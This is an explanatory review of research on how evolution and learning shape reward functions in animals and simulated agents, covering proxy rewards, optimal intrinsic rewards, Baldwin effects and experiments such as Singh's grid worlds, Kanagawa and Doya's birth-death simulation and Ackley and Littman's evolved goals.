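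Experience gradually overwrites these inborn expectations, so they stop helping. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) also found that for algorithms that adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating future reward, potential-based shaping has no effect on the average adjustment and can make individual adjustments noisier. A learner with a serious or permanent limitation may therefore do better with a reward function that would mislead an ideal learner.

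### Why a short life favours a proxy

An invented example shows what selection does with such rewards. Suppose that an animal gains nothing until it has learned to obtain its reward, and from then on gains fitness at a steady rate equal to the reward's validity. With a lifetime of $T$ steps, a validity of $v$ and a learning time of $L$, its fitness is

$$W = v\,(T - L)$$

or zero if it dies before it has learned. Let the lifetime be 1,000 steps, and compare three reward functions. One rewards the true goal, which is worth the most but takes 600 steps to learn. Another rewards a good proxy, and the last rewards something worthless that the animal can obtain almost at once.

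| What is rewarded | Validity | Learning time | Fitness | Reward collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true goal | 1 | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| A good proxy | 0.8 | 100 | 720 | 900 |
| Something worthless | 0 | 1 | 0 | 999 |

Selection favours the proxy by a wide margin, because an animal that pursues the true goal spends most of its life learning. The last column assumes that the animal receives one unit of reward per step once it has learned. The worthless reward function would win if the outer loop selected for this reward instead of fitness, but natural selection cannot do that.

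The answer is therefore opposite for the two meanings of "easily satisfied". Selection favours a short learning time only in combination with validity, so even a very short learning time can't make up for zero validity.

How much validity will selection give up for speed? To replace a reward with validity $v$ and learning time $L$, a reward that needs no learning at all must have a validity above

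$$v\left(1 - \frac{L}{T}\right)$$

For the true goal this is 0.4, so quite a crude proxy could replace it. For the good proxy it is 0.72. Learning with the good proxy takes only a tenth of the animal's life, so selection would favour a proxy that needs no learning time only if it were at most a tenth less valid. Selection for quicker rewards therefore weakens as learning time falls.

The proxy's advantage also depends on how long the animal lives. The true goal yields more than the proxy when $T - 600$ exceeds $0.8\,(T - 100)$, which means a lifetime longer than 2,600 steps. Faster learning also favours the true goal. If the animal learned everything ten times as fast, the true goal would yield 940 and the proxy 792, even with a lifetime of 1,000 steps.

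This arithmetic treats each animal as having a single reward. Real animals have many, and an individual learner tends to pursue whichever gives it the most for the least effort. If the animal in the example had inherited the worthless reward as well as the proxy, it would collect the worthless one all its life. Learning, the inner loop, therefore pulls towards rewards that take little effort. But animals that inherit an effortless, worthless reward leave fewer descendants, so selection, the outer loop, works against inheriting it.

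### Rewards that compensate for a limitation

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) makes a more general version of this argument about engineers who build artificial agents. Engineers normally give an agent their own goal as its reward. Sorg and colleagues argue that this is often a mistake when the agent has limited computing power, and that the best reward depends on the specific limitation. An agent that can't plan far ahead may need a reward for visiting places it hasn't been to recently, while one that can't model part of its world accurately may need a penalty for going there.

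They conjecture that an agent with no limitations would gain nothing from a reward separate from the engineer's goal, because it would already find the best way to achieve that goal. An agent that acts at random would gain nothing either, because it ignores any reward. The benefit should therefore be greatest for agents between these extremes. In a small foraging simulation where food was never more than eight steps away, a separate reward helped agents that planned ahead by fewer than eight steps. It made no difference to agents that planned eight or more steps ahead or didn't plan at all.

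The invented example follows the same pattern if we treat a short life as the limitation. An animal that lives fewer than 100 steps can't learn to obtain either the proxy or the true goal. The proxy's advantage rises to 400 at a lifetime of 600 steps, shrinks to 320 at 1,000 and vanishes at 2,600. But a longer life doesn't remove every limitation. If an animal can't see its food from a distance and can't remember where it has looked, it may always need a reward for exploring.

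The optimal reward function therefore depends partly on the learner's weaknesses. A reward that works well for a learner may do harm after the learner improves, because it still encourages behaviour that worked around a problem that no longer exists.

Gupta and colleagues build on the work of Singh's group. Their method uses an outer loop to adjust a mixture of a designer's original reward and extra rewards that may be badly chosen. The loop scores each mixture only by how well the resulting behaviour does on the original reward, so it can reduce the weight of a misleading extra reward to zero. Many mixtures may score equally well, so they also add a preference for those that work even when the learner is short-sighted. This preference favours rewards that arrive promptly and point towards the designer's goal.

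They point out that frequent reward isn't enough for fast learning. If an agent loses one point for every step it takes before reaching its goal, it gets constant feedback, but the feedback doesn't indicate which way to go, so learning can still take a very long time.

### Why people want things other than offspring

Economists describe what people want with a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. They usually take this function as given, but some have asked why evolution would produce people who value food, sex and status for their own sake when evolutionary success depends only on descendants. The agents in their models mostly reason from beliefs instead of learning by trial and error, so these economists study the effects of ignorance, not slow learning.

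Samuelson and Swinkels consider an agent that must accept or reject an opportunity, such as a meal. It forms an estimate $\delta$ of how much accepting would raise its chance of reproductive success. The true difference is $\Delta$. If success is worth 1 to the agent and it also gets a utility of $y$ from the meal itself, it accepts whenever $y + \delta$ is above zero. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best value of $y$ satisfies

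$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0$$

The agent should be undecided exactly when the meal would make no difference on average. If its estimates are right, this gives $y = 0$, so it should care only about success. A taste for the meal is useful only to correct errors in those estimates.

One of their examples can be put in terms of a forager. Suppose the forager knows exactly how likely it is to succeed if it eats, and this chance is drawn evenly from 0 to 1. If it goes without food, its real chance is always one third, but it doesn't know this, and its guesses are spread evenly from 0 to 1. When it believes the two options are equally good, its chance with the food averages one half, so eating is actually better by one sixth. If it believes eating is better by $t$, the true difference averages $\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{t}{2}$, which is zero when $t$ is $-\tfrac{1}{3}$. The forager therefore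 does best if it eats whenever $t$ is above $-\tfrac{1}{3}$, which it will do if its taste for the food is worth a third as much as success itself.

The strength of a taste thus needn't match the importance of its object. An agent that likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship, however important courtship is. Tastes should be strong where the agent's judgement is unreliable. If the true difference averages $a + bt$ when the agent's estimate is $t$, the best taste is $a/b$. A small $b$ means that the estimate is a poor guide to the truth. With $a$ at 0.1, lowering $b$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the best taste from 0.1 to 1. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why we can't go more than a few seconds without blinking, since we are unlikely ever to have reliable information that holding off would be a good idea.

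Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution can change an animal's tastes more easily than it can correct its beliefs. A mutation can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, and selection will keep the change if it helps, however complicated the reason. Building a brain that knows how vitamin A affects health would take far more trial and error. An individual also couldn't learn fast enough which nutrients lead to healthy births.

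Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, divide the relevant knowledge in two. Some facts have stayed the same over evolutionary time, such as that fatty food provides energy. Others are local, such as where the prey is today. For an individual to establish the value of food from scratch would be "expensive and pointless", but no inherited taste could tell it where to hunt. Under certain conditions, they prove that the best possible choices result from a utility function of the form

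$$U = y + \alpha(x, s)$$

Here $y$ is the number of offspring, adjusted for quality, $x$ is what the individual does, $s$ is the facts that have stayed the same, and $\alpha$ is an inherited taste for certain actions. Their examples show that inherited information should get more weight the more precise it is compared with the individual's own. In one example, people whose immune systems are a good match for ours seem to smell pleasant to us. Nobody is born knowing that this match matters for children's health, and it would be very hard to learn from experience.

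Both models solve for the best utility function and assume that selection has had time to reach it. They explain why evolution would favour a taste for food over a desire for descendants alone, but they can't rule out that drift or a recent change in the environment has left an animal with a useless taste.

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, ask how demanding a reward should be. In their model, the brain can produce only a limited range of happiness, and it can't tell two options apart if the happiness it expects from them is nearly the same. They prove that the best design is a threshold, with full happiness for results above it and none for results below. If the brain can detect all but very small differences in expected happiness, the threshold sits at the average result of the best available choice.

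Suppose a forager's best strategy brings in an average of 100 fruits a day, a slightly worse one brings in 95, and luck makes the daily totals vary in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the forager is happy when it reaches a threshold of 100 fruits, the better strategy makes it happy on 50% of days and the worse one on 31%, a difference that is easy to notice. If the threshold is 60, both strategies make it happy on more than 99.9% of days, and it can't tell which is better. A threshold of 140 would be just as uninformative, because the forager would almost never be happy with either strategy.

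Rayo and Becker conclude that the threshold should move with the animal's opportunities. In the simplest version with changing conditions, the threshold equals the animal's previous result, so happiness depends on doing better than last time. For this learner, the squirrel's permanent pleasure is no longer harmless, because it uses up part of a limited range of happiness that could have helped the squirrel distinguish good choices from bad ones.

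This is a strong reason to doubt that selection favours rewards an animal gets regardless of what it does. It bears less on rewards for worthless activities, because Rayo and Becker assume that happiness depends on things that helped our ancestors reproduce, such as health and wealth, and work out only how much of those things it should take to make us happy.

### How a learned value could become innate

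The economists explain why an inherited taste would be useful but not what part learning plays in producing it. Singh and colleagues distinguish innate rewards from those an animal acquires by learning that something predicts an innate reward. They expect innate rewards to reflect what is true across the environments a species lives in, and learned ones what is true in one animal's surroundings. In one of their simulations, the best innate reward encouraged opening boxes, which held food in every environment, while each agent had to learn where its own boxes were.

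They don't describe how a learned value might become an innate one. The Baldwin effect suggests a way, although this is an inference from combining the two ideas, not a published result. Suppose the young in each generation of a bird species learn that rustling leaves mean grubs, and come to like the rustle because grubs follow it. A mutant that likes the rustle from birth doesn't have to learn this, so it starts looking for grubs under the leaves sooner. If rustling means grubs for long enough, the mutation spreads and the inborn liking replaces the learned one.

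To see which cues this process favours, we have to separate the time it takes to discover that a cue is valuable, $D$, from the time it then takes to learn to obtain what it leads to, $G$. Extending the invented example, suppose that a bird gains one unit of fitness per step once it can catch grubs. Without the inborn taste its fitness is $T - D - G$. With the taste it is $T - G$ in places where rustling means grubs. In other places the bird searches in vain all its life and gets nothing, while a bird without the taste discovers some other cue, which takes it just as long. If rustling means grubs in a share $s$ of the places where a bird might grow up, the inborn taste pays on average when

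$$s > 1 - \frac{D}{T - G}$$

With a lifetime of 1,000 steps, this gives the following values:

| Time to discover the cue's value | Time to learn to obtain the food | Share of places where the cue must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 97% |
| 300 | 100 | 67% |
| 300 | 10 | 70% |
| 300 | 600 | 25% |

An inborn taste for a cue that birds quickly discover for themselves is beneficial only if the cue is reliable almost everywhere. If the cue takes ten times as long to discover, the taste is still beneficial when the cue fails in a third of places. Making the food easier to obtain slightly raises the share of places where the cue must be reliable, because the bird then has more of its life left and loses a smaller part of it to discovery. The process therefore favours cues that are stable and hard to discover, whether or not the food is easy to obtain. This agrees with Rayo and Robson, and with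 Morgan and colleagues' finding that selection makes important, hard-to-learn traits innate.

The requirement for stability would be even stricter if the whole population faced the same conditions at once, because one bad generation would then wipe out every bird with the taste. The discovery also can't be so hard that it takes longer than a lifetime, because no bird would make it in time. A mutation for liking the rustle could still spread, but by ordinary selection without help from learning.

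When a learned value becomes innate, it stops adjusting to experience. Singh and colleagues note that a learned reward loses its appeal unless the innate reward it predicts keeps following it, while an innate reward doesn't. A bird that has learned to like rustling will stop liking it in a place where it finds no grubs, but a bird born liking it will keep searching. This persistence can be an advantage if the food appears only later in life, because the bird will have practised searching by then.

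This process still produces quicker rewards, even though selection doesn't favour them for being quick. A cue can acquire learned value only by coming before the reward it predicts, so when that value becomes innate, the new reward comes earlier than the old one. Cues that come long before the food are probably the hardest to discover, so an innate liking for them would help the most, but more can also go wrong between the cue and the food. The bird that likes rustling gets its reward before it has caught anything, and on a windy day it gets the reward even when there is nothing to catch.

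## What rewards emerged when researchers searched for them or let them evolve?

A bird that likes the sound of rustling leaves may find grubs sooner, but if it likes the sound too much, it will stay and listen instead of feeding. Singh and colleagues tested thousands of reward functions on simulated agents to find how strong such a preference should be. Rewarding something with no value of its own helped the agents, but only when the reward's strength was within a narrow range.

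### A small penalty for thirst

Singh and colleagues placed each agent on a six-by-six grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner held food and another held water, and their positions varied between lives but not within one. Eating kept the agent from being hungry for one step, and each step without hunger added one unit of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The two corners were at least five steps apart, so even an agent that walked straight from the water to the food had at most a 59% chance of arriving able to eat.

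The search covered 3,240 reward functions. Each one assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst, and the agents learned from these numbers over lives of 75,000 steps. The best reward function was this one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Agents were hungry nearly all the time, so the difference that mattered was the 0.04 in the top row, which acts as a penalty for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalised thirst, and fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Some other reward functions made avoiding thirst so attractive that agents kept drinking and ate too little.

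The best reward function avoids this trap because water only reduces a penalty and never brings a positive reward. The agents' discount factor was 0.99, so a reward of −0.01 at every step forever adds up to −1 after discounting. By the same calculation, the rewards of an agent that remains hungry and thirsty would total −5, while those of an agent that stays by the water and drinks whenever it gets thirsty would total about −1.4. The agent therefore has a reason to drink, but it also has a reason to leave the water, because a single meal brings at least 0.5.

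The small negative rewards for being hungry also encouraged exploration. A newborn agent expected a reward near zero from every action. Because being hungry always brought a small penalty, the actions it had tried soon looked worse than those it hadn't. Singh and colleagues suspect that the simplest fitness-based reward, which was positive for eating and zero otherwise, did very poorly because it lacked this effect.

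### Boxes that were empty at first

In the other experiment, the food was in two boxes. If an agent opened a box and didn't eat the food on the next step, the food escaped. Open boxes closed again at random. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions under two conditions. In one, agents lived for 10,000 steps and a closed box always held food. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half.

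No action in that first half could raise an agent's fitness. Yet the best reward function for these agents encouraged them to open boxes from the start, again through a smaller penalty. A hungry agent got −0.01 while a box was half open and −0.05 at almost all other times. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes while the boxes were still empty, and they ate at a nearly constant rate once food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward began to learn only then that boxes led to food, so they ate less at first.

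These agents' reward function scored well because the boxes eventually held food in every life, though the reward would have seemed worthless to anyone who watched only the first 10,000 steps. If the boxes had never held food, every reward function would have scored zero, and the search could not have distinguished a preference for boxes from any other preference.

Neither experiment simulated evolution. Singh and colleagues tested each candidate reward separately, and no agent inherited anything from another. Their results show which rewards selection would favour if all the candidates competed, but they can't show a Baldwin effect, because there were no genes that learning could influence. They also don't show whether a population that started with a poor reward would ever reach the narrow peak at 0.04.

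### Searching with programs instead of a list

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exhaustive search with genetic programming, which breeds small computer programs by altering and recombining the better ones. Each program was a reward function for the food-and-water grid. When the programs took only the agent's hunger and thirst as input, the search found a reward function that beat the best of the 3,240, because it could use values between the ones Singh and colleagues had tried. When the programs also took the agent's position as input, the search was slower for about ten generations and then did slightly better.

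Niekum also gave some programs two or four extra inputs that were random numbers. A program could have uselessly rewarded the agent whenever one of these numbers was high. The extra inputs hardly slowed the search, so such rewards did not take over. But this was an easy test, because the agent couldn't influence the random numbers and rewarding them only added noise to its learning. A squirrel with a taste for pebbles, by contrast, can look for pebbles instead of food.

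### A reward that always pays

In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) trained an agent to play Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, from the pixels on the screen. They divided the screen into the area behind the opponent, the area between the paddles and the area behind the agent's own paddle. Each reward signal gave the agent either 0 or 1 while the ball was in a given area, so there were eight possible signals. These included the easiest reward possible, which gives 1 wherever the ball is.

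Muszyński and colleagues ran a separate selection for each of three goals: winning points, losing points and keeping the ball in play. They started with three random signals and trained an agent on each. After every million steps of training they tested the agents, removed the worst signal for each goal and added new signals until they had tried all eight. They also trained every signal to the end without removing any, which gave these averages over eight tests of 100,000 steps:

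| Where the ball earns a reward | Points won | Points lost | Steps per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent | 337 | 495 | 122 |
| Anywhere except behind the agent | 180 | 370 | 187 |
| Between the paddles | 86 | 466 | 187 |
| Everywhere | 6 | 1,321 | 76 |
| Nowhere | 0 | 1,342 | 75 |
| (Paddle moving at random) | 64 | 981 | 96 |

The signal that rewarded the agent everywhere gave it the maximum reward without any learning, and the agent learned no more from it than from a signal that never gave reward. Selection eliminated this signal for all three goals. The signal that survived as the best for winning gave reward when the ball was behind the opponent, and the best for keeping the ball in play gave reward when the ball was anywhere except behind the agent.

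When the goal was to lose, however, a signal that never gave any reward survived. An untrained paddle already loses nearly every point, so several signals did almost equally well, and Muszyński and colleagues broke ties at random. A useless reward can therefore survive when an agent doesn't need to learn to be fit.

They also compared a reward that lasted as long as the ball was behind the opponent with the usual one, which comes only when the agent scores. With the usual reward, the agent won slightly more points on average, 361 against 337, but its learning was less stable. At one test, it was stuck with its paddle near the bottom of the screen and won no points. One bad test can be enough to eliminate a reward, and Muszyński and colleagues calculate that the usual reward would have missed the final round 39% of the time. This kind of selection favours rewards that lead to reliable learning,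 even if average performance is somewhat lower.

### Teaching signals that differ from the best action

A learner can also inherit a teaching signal, which specifies what it should have done rather than only how well it did, as a reward does. Nolfi and Floreano, in *Learning and Evolution*, describe an experiment on small two-wheeled robots that Nolfi and Domenico Parisi published in 1997. Each robot had to find an invisible target in an arena with either dark or bright walls. Its sensors detected bright walls from about 6 centimetres away but dark ones from only about 1 centimetre, so it had to steer differently in the two arenas, with no advance information about which one it would be in.

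The robot's network had two outputs that drove the wheels and two that produced the teaching signal. Throughout the robot's life, learning moved the wheel outputs towards the teaching outputs. The connections that produced the teaching signal were innate and never changed during life. Selection kept the robots that reached the target fastest.

Robots that learned in this way were worse at birth than robots that couldn't learn, but ended up better. When Nolfi and Parisi let the teaching outputs drive the wheels directly, the robots did significantly worse, which suggests that the teaching signal was not a description of ideal driving. Nolfi and Parisi's *Good teaching inputs do not correspond to desired responses* (1994) reported an earlier version of this finding.

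A simple example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a robot's wheel output starts at 0.2 and should be 0.6, and the robot lives only long enough for learning to close half the gap between the output and the teaching signal. A signal of 0.6 would bring the output to 0.4, and a signal of 1.0 would bring it to 0.6. So a slow learner does best with a signal beyond the correct output, but a faster learner following the same signal would overshoot.

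Nolfi and Parisi also tested robots that had the evolved teaching signal but random starting connections to the wheels. These robots got steadily better at matching the signal but no better at exploring the arena, so they improved by their inherited standard without gaining fitness. The signal was useful only in combination with the starting behaviour that had evolved alongside it, so we can't judge an evolved standard apart from the learner that uses it.

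Evolved teaching signals don't always help. In *Neuroevolution of Auto-Teaching Architectures*, Robinson and Bullinaria simulated foragers that had to bury food in summer to survive a winter without any. When the foragers could sense the season and their own energy, those with fixed connections did as well as those that taught themselves, so there was little selection either to improve the teaching signal or to remove it. When they could sense only the nearest food, foragers with fixed connections survived about 410 days and self-teaching ones about 450. The self-teaching foragers buried food when young and later switched once to eating whatever they found. When each connection could evolve its own learning rate, foragers switched back and forth many times and regularly survived to the 5,000-day limit.

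These signals may work only for as long as the lifetimes in which they evolved. In *Robustness in the long run*, Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag found that self-teaching robots can start to behave unpredictably, even dangerously, when they run for longer than they did during evolution. Selection never tested what robots would learn from the signals beyond that length of time.

### Rewards that spread by birth and death

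In the searches above, researchers scored each candidate and chose which to keep. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) used no such scoring. Its simulated agents moved around a walled area and ate the food they touched. Those with more energy were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Each newborn inherited its parent's reward function with small random changes, but its network started with random connections. Because newborns inherited no skills, natural selection could speed up their learning only by changing the reward function. The simulation is therefore an unusually direct test of whether evolved rewards become easier to satisfy.

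Each agent's reward at time $t$ was

$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\,n_t + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,|a_t|$$

where $n_t$ is the number of food items it has just eaten and $|a_t|$ is how hard it is pushing itself along. The two weights, $w_{\text{food}}$ and $w_{\text{act}}$, started near zero and could evolve to anything between −10 and 10. Kanagawa and Doya expected a positive weight for food and a negative one for movement, because movement uses up energy.

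After 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was strongly positive in all five runs. The movement weight was slightly negative in three runs, as the researchers had expected, but strongly positive in the other two.

A reward for moving is very easy to satisfy, because a newborn gets it at once, whether or not there is any food. It can also far outweigh the reward for eating. For example, according to the formula, an agent with a food weight of 5 and a movement weight of 1 that pushes with a force of 100 gets one unit of reward at every step for moving and five units for each meal. In this simulation, meals occurred roughly once every 1,000 steps. Moving that hard also uses twice as much energy as the agent's body uses at rest.

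Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this reward helps the young, who would otherwise have nothing to learn from until they found food by chance, and that it may hinder adults who already know how to forage. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the earlier argument that short-lived learners benefit from a quick proxy. Agents lived for 6,310 steps on average and updated their behaviour every 1,024 steps, so the average agent updated only about six times. The movement reward didn't replace the food reward, which remained strong in the same runs. An agent rewarded for moving fast can still steer towards food, so it may pursue both rewards at once.

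The results changed with the food supply:

| Environment | Average life in steps | Meals per 1,000 steps | Food weight | Movement weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,310 | 1.0 | Strongly positive | Strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Larger area, same amount of food | 5,718 | 0.8 | Positive | Positive or negative, but slightly lower |
| Food in a patch that moves | 6,794 | 0.96 | Positive | Mostly negative in all five runs |
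| Food in a patch that stays put | 74,318 | 3.9 | Little change | Little change |
| Smaller area, same amount of food | 120,668 | 4.5 | Slightly positive | No clear trend |

Where food was plentiful, agents did well regardless of what they found rewarding, so selection on their rewards was weak. Where the food patch kept moving, survival was about as hard as in the standard environment, yet the harmful reward for movement didn't evolve. Kanagawa and Doya think learning matters more there, because an agent can't rely on being born near food. With only five runs per environment, though, the difference could be partly due to chance.

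Kanagawa and Doya then added a poor food that supplied only a fifth as much energy as the normal kind. The reward for eating it varied widely, from mostly negative to positive. A dislike of poor food might help an agent by keeping it searching for better food. They also added poison, which drained roughly half as much energy as a normal meal supplied. In most runs the agents evolved a positive reward for eating the poison, which is harder to explain.

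This is the clearest case in these experiments of a harmful reward spreading, but it doesn't show that selection favoured the reward. Kanagawa and Doya found that the weights for poison and poor food kept wandering while the weight for normal food settled, and they conclude that less important rewards can vary the way personal preferences do. Drift would produce this pattern. If chance alone decided each weight's sign, there would be a 50% chance that most of five runs ended with a positive weight. So a useless or harmful taste can become common by chance when selection against it is weak.

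### When the best reward keeps changing

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, give another reason why an evolved reward may fit badly. The definition of an optimal reward function assumes a fixed range of environments. But an animal's environment includes other animals, which are also learning and evolving. Abrantes and colleagues express this by making the next situation $s^i_{t+1}$ of agent $i$ depend on the behaviour of everyone else:

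$$E^i = p(s^i_{t+1} \mid s^i_t,\, a^i_t,\, \pi^{-i})$$

Here $s^i_t$ is the agent's present situation, $a^i_t$ is its action, and $\pi^{-i}$ is how all the other agents behave. When $\pi^{-i}$ changes, the same action can lead to a different result, so a reward that used to encourage useful behaviour may stop doing so. Selection then adjusts the reward, which changes how agents behave and so changes $\pi^{-i}$ again. Abrantes and colleagues conclude that the reward function has no clear fixed point to reach.

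Suppose squirrels evolve to enjoy watching their neighbours bury nuts, because it helps them steal. As this trait spreads, selection favours neighbours that bury their nuts out of sight. Squirrels still enjoy watching, but they find fewer nuts.

A simple calculation shows how far behind a reward can fall. Suppose that the best strength for a reward changes by $m$ each generation, always in the same direction, and that selection then closes a fraction $k$ of the gap between the actual strength and the best one. The gap settles at

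$$\frac{(1-k)\,m}{k}$$

The reward lags by one generation's worth of change if selection closes half the gap each generation, and by nine generations' worth if it closes a tenth.

Abrantes and colleagues argue for this lag but don't measure it. The lag should matter most for rewards whose value depends on what others do, such as the squirrels' liking for watching. If more animals like sweet things, there may be fewer berries for each animal, but each berry still has the same energy. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, agents competed for food throughout, and the food reward still settled at a high value.

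A lag can leave a population with a useless reward, but only because that reward was once useful. The lag doesn't favor rewards that are easier to satisfy. Abrantes and colleagues avoid the problem in their simulations by giving every agent a fixed reward for the survival and spread of its genes, including the copies in its relatives. They acknowledge that such a reward is possible only in a simulation.

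### Rewards that parents revise

A population could follow a changing environment more closely if its rewards changed with experience as well as by selection. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated creatures whose rewards change in both ways. Each creature inherits from its mother a weight for every kind of reward and an expectation of how much of that reward it should have collected by a given age. When it gives birth, it raises both the weight and the expectation if it has collected more than expected, lowers both if it has collected less, and passes the revised values on. This is more like Lamarckian inheritance, or parents teaching their children what to value, than like the Baldwin effect.

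By itself, this rule should pull rewards towards whatever is easy to get. A creature that finds plenty of something passes on a stronger taste for it, whether or not it is useful. Bailey tested the rule with coins, which earned a reward of 0.3 each but provided no energy or offspring. In populations with fixed rewards, up to 30 new coins every ten seconds did no harm, but 50 or more always led to extinction, because the creatures spent their time collecting coins instead of eating and breeding.

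Bailey then gradually raised the supply of coins far above that level. All 80 populations with fixed rewards died out. Those that kept learning lasted longer, but they were learning to collect coins, so more practice couldn't save them. Of 22 populations that revised their rewards, 18 survived, and their average reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to 0.03 or 0.04.

The pull towards easy rewards appeared early on. Some mothers collected many coins and passed on a higher reward for them, and for a while the reward rose in their descendants. But creatures that spent their time on coins had fewer young on average. Mothers who collected fewer coins than expected left more descendants and passed on a lower reward. Differences in the number of offspring therefore determined which revisions spread, outweighing the rule's bias towards easy rewards.

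Two features of the simulation limit what we can conclude about animals. All the creatures shared one neural network, which learned from everyone's rewards, so a creature born with a weaker taste for coins still behaved like its neighbours. A change in taste affected behaviour only as it spread through the population. Bailey also never let ordinary mutation and selection change the rewards. In the populations with fixed rewards, evolution could alter only the creatures' bodies and other inherited traits. The experiment shows that revising rewards can rescue a population from a worthless reward, but not that natural selection would have failed to do so.

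In other runs, the creatures grew up without coins and started with almost no reward for them. When Bailey introduced coins, the reward stayed close to zero. When he instead introduced "vitamins", which were just as easy to collect but gave the creatures energy and made them more likely to breed, the reward rose to the maximum of 1. Bailey also checked whether creatures would inflate their own rewards when conditions stayed constant, and found no steady increase. He suggests that the need to survive limits such inflation, because a creature that spends more time on one activity has less time for others.

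The taste for coins didn't always disappear, however. When bodies could evolve as well and the supply of coins rose slowly, the creatures became smaller and shorter-lived and began breeding at a lower body mass. Most of these populations survived, and they ended up with so many creatures that together they collected nearly all the coins without neglecting food or breeding, even though each creature's reward for a coin was still only about 0.03.

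## What happens to an evolved reward once the behaviour it taught is innate?

Kanagawa and Doya's agents inherited no skills, so every newborn needed some reward to learn how to find food. Real animals can inherit skills as well as rewards. If approaching food becomes innate, a newborn no longer has to enjoy food to learn to approach it, and selection may stop maintaining the enjoyment. David Ackley and Michael Littman saw signs of this in a simulation they presented in 1990, in which both the goals and the behaviour could evolve.

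### A world without a score

In Ackley and Littman's simulation, as Mitchell describes it in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, agents move around a grid that contains food, predators and hiding places. An agent dies if it runs out of energy or a predator kills it. If it stores enough energy, it reproduces by copying its genes with occasional mutations, or by mixing them with a neighbour's. The agents have no fitness score, so genes spread only if their carriers live long enough to reproduce.

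Each agent has two neural networks. The evaluation network takes in what the agent can see and how much energy it has, and outputs one number rating how good the situation is. Its connection strengths never change during the agent's life, so it acts as the agent's inherited goals. The action network takes in the same information and picks one of four directions to move. The agent inherits this network's starting connection strengths, and learning then changes them. The genes specify 84 connection strengths at four bits each, or 336 bits in total.

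The agent's reward is the change in its own evaluation from one step to the next:

$$r_t = E(x_t) - E(x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is what the agent senses at time $t$ and $E$ is its evaluation network. If the network rates being near food highly, a step towards food brings a positive reward, and the agent becomes more likely to take that step again. The agent also immediately repeats each learning update up to 20 times.

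Under this rule, an agent whose evaluation network rated every situation excellent would get no reward and learn nothing. That would seriously handicap an agent that still had to learn to eat, but not one born knowing how.

### Which populations lasted longest

Ackley and Littman ran each kind of population 100 times, for up to a million steps, and compared how long the populations lasted before extinction. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, report that populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest on average. Populations that could learn but not evolve lasted almost as long, while those that could evolve but not learn died out much sooner. About 60% of the evolution-only populations had died out by step 1,500.

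The original paper gave no statistical tests and left out many of the settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, therefore rebuilt the world with settings of their own and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, stopping every run at 2,000 steps:

| Population | Average survival in steps | Still alive at step 2,000 |
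|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 9% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2% |

Adding learning to evolution extended survival by about 29%, compared with 6% for adding evolution to learning. The short runs probably explain part of the difference. An agent with full energy can make about 330 moves before it starves, so 2,000 steps may allow too few generations for selection to improve a random network. It is less clear why evolution alone did slightly worse than moving at random. The agents' design also mattered a lot. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of if-then rules, agents that only learned survived for 1,149 steps on average, longer than neural agents that both learned and evolved.

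Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found a similar benefit in another simulated world, where learning kept badly adapted agents alive while evolution alone led to extinction. But learning also had a hiding effect, because the badly adapted genes survived too.

Natural selection can favour traits that help an individual reproduce without helping its population survive. In *Out of Control*, the journalist Kevin Kelly recounts that Ackley edited the genes of some evolved agents so that they could use resources they had been missing. The edited agents did better individually than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. So we can't tell directly from the survival figures which inherited goals helped individuals to reproduce, and we need to look at the genes instead.

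### The reversal in the food genes

Ackley and Littman tracked two sets of genes related to food. One affected how highly the evaluation network rated being near food. The other affected whether the action network made a newborn approach food before any learning.

In the early generations, the evaluation genes stayed fairly constant across the population while the action genes varied. Later, the action genes became the more constant ones.

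Genes that matter for survival tend to stay constant because agents with harmful mutations in them leave fewer offspring, while genes that matter little accumulate mutations. Early on, an agent seems to have needed the right goal, which let it learn to approach food from almost any starting behaviour. Once approaching food was innate, the agent could eat without the goal, so the genes for the goal could accumulate mutations. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a version of the Baldwin effect.

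This is better evidence about real genomes than Hinton and Nowlan's model, where each gene directly set one part of the solution. Here the genes set connection strengths, and behaviour depended on many of them at once. But Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength. The 2026 reconstruction doesn't settle the matter either. According to Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, the original paper reported such effects in runs of over three million steps, more than a thousand times as long as theirs.

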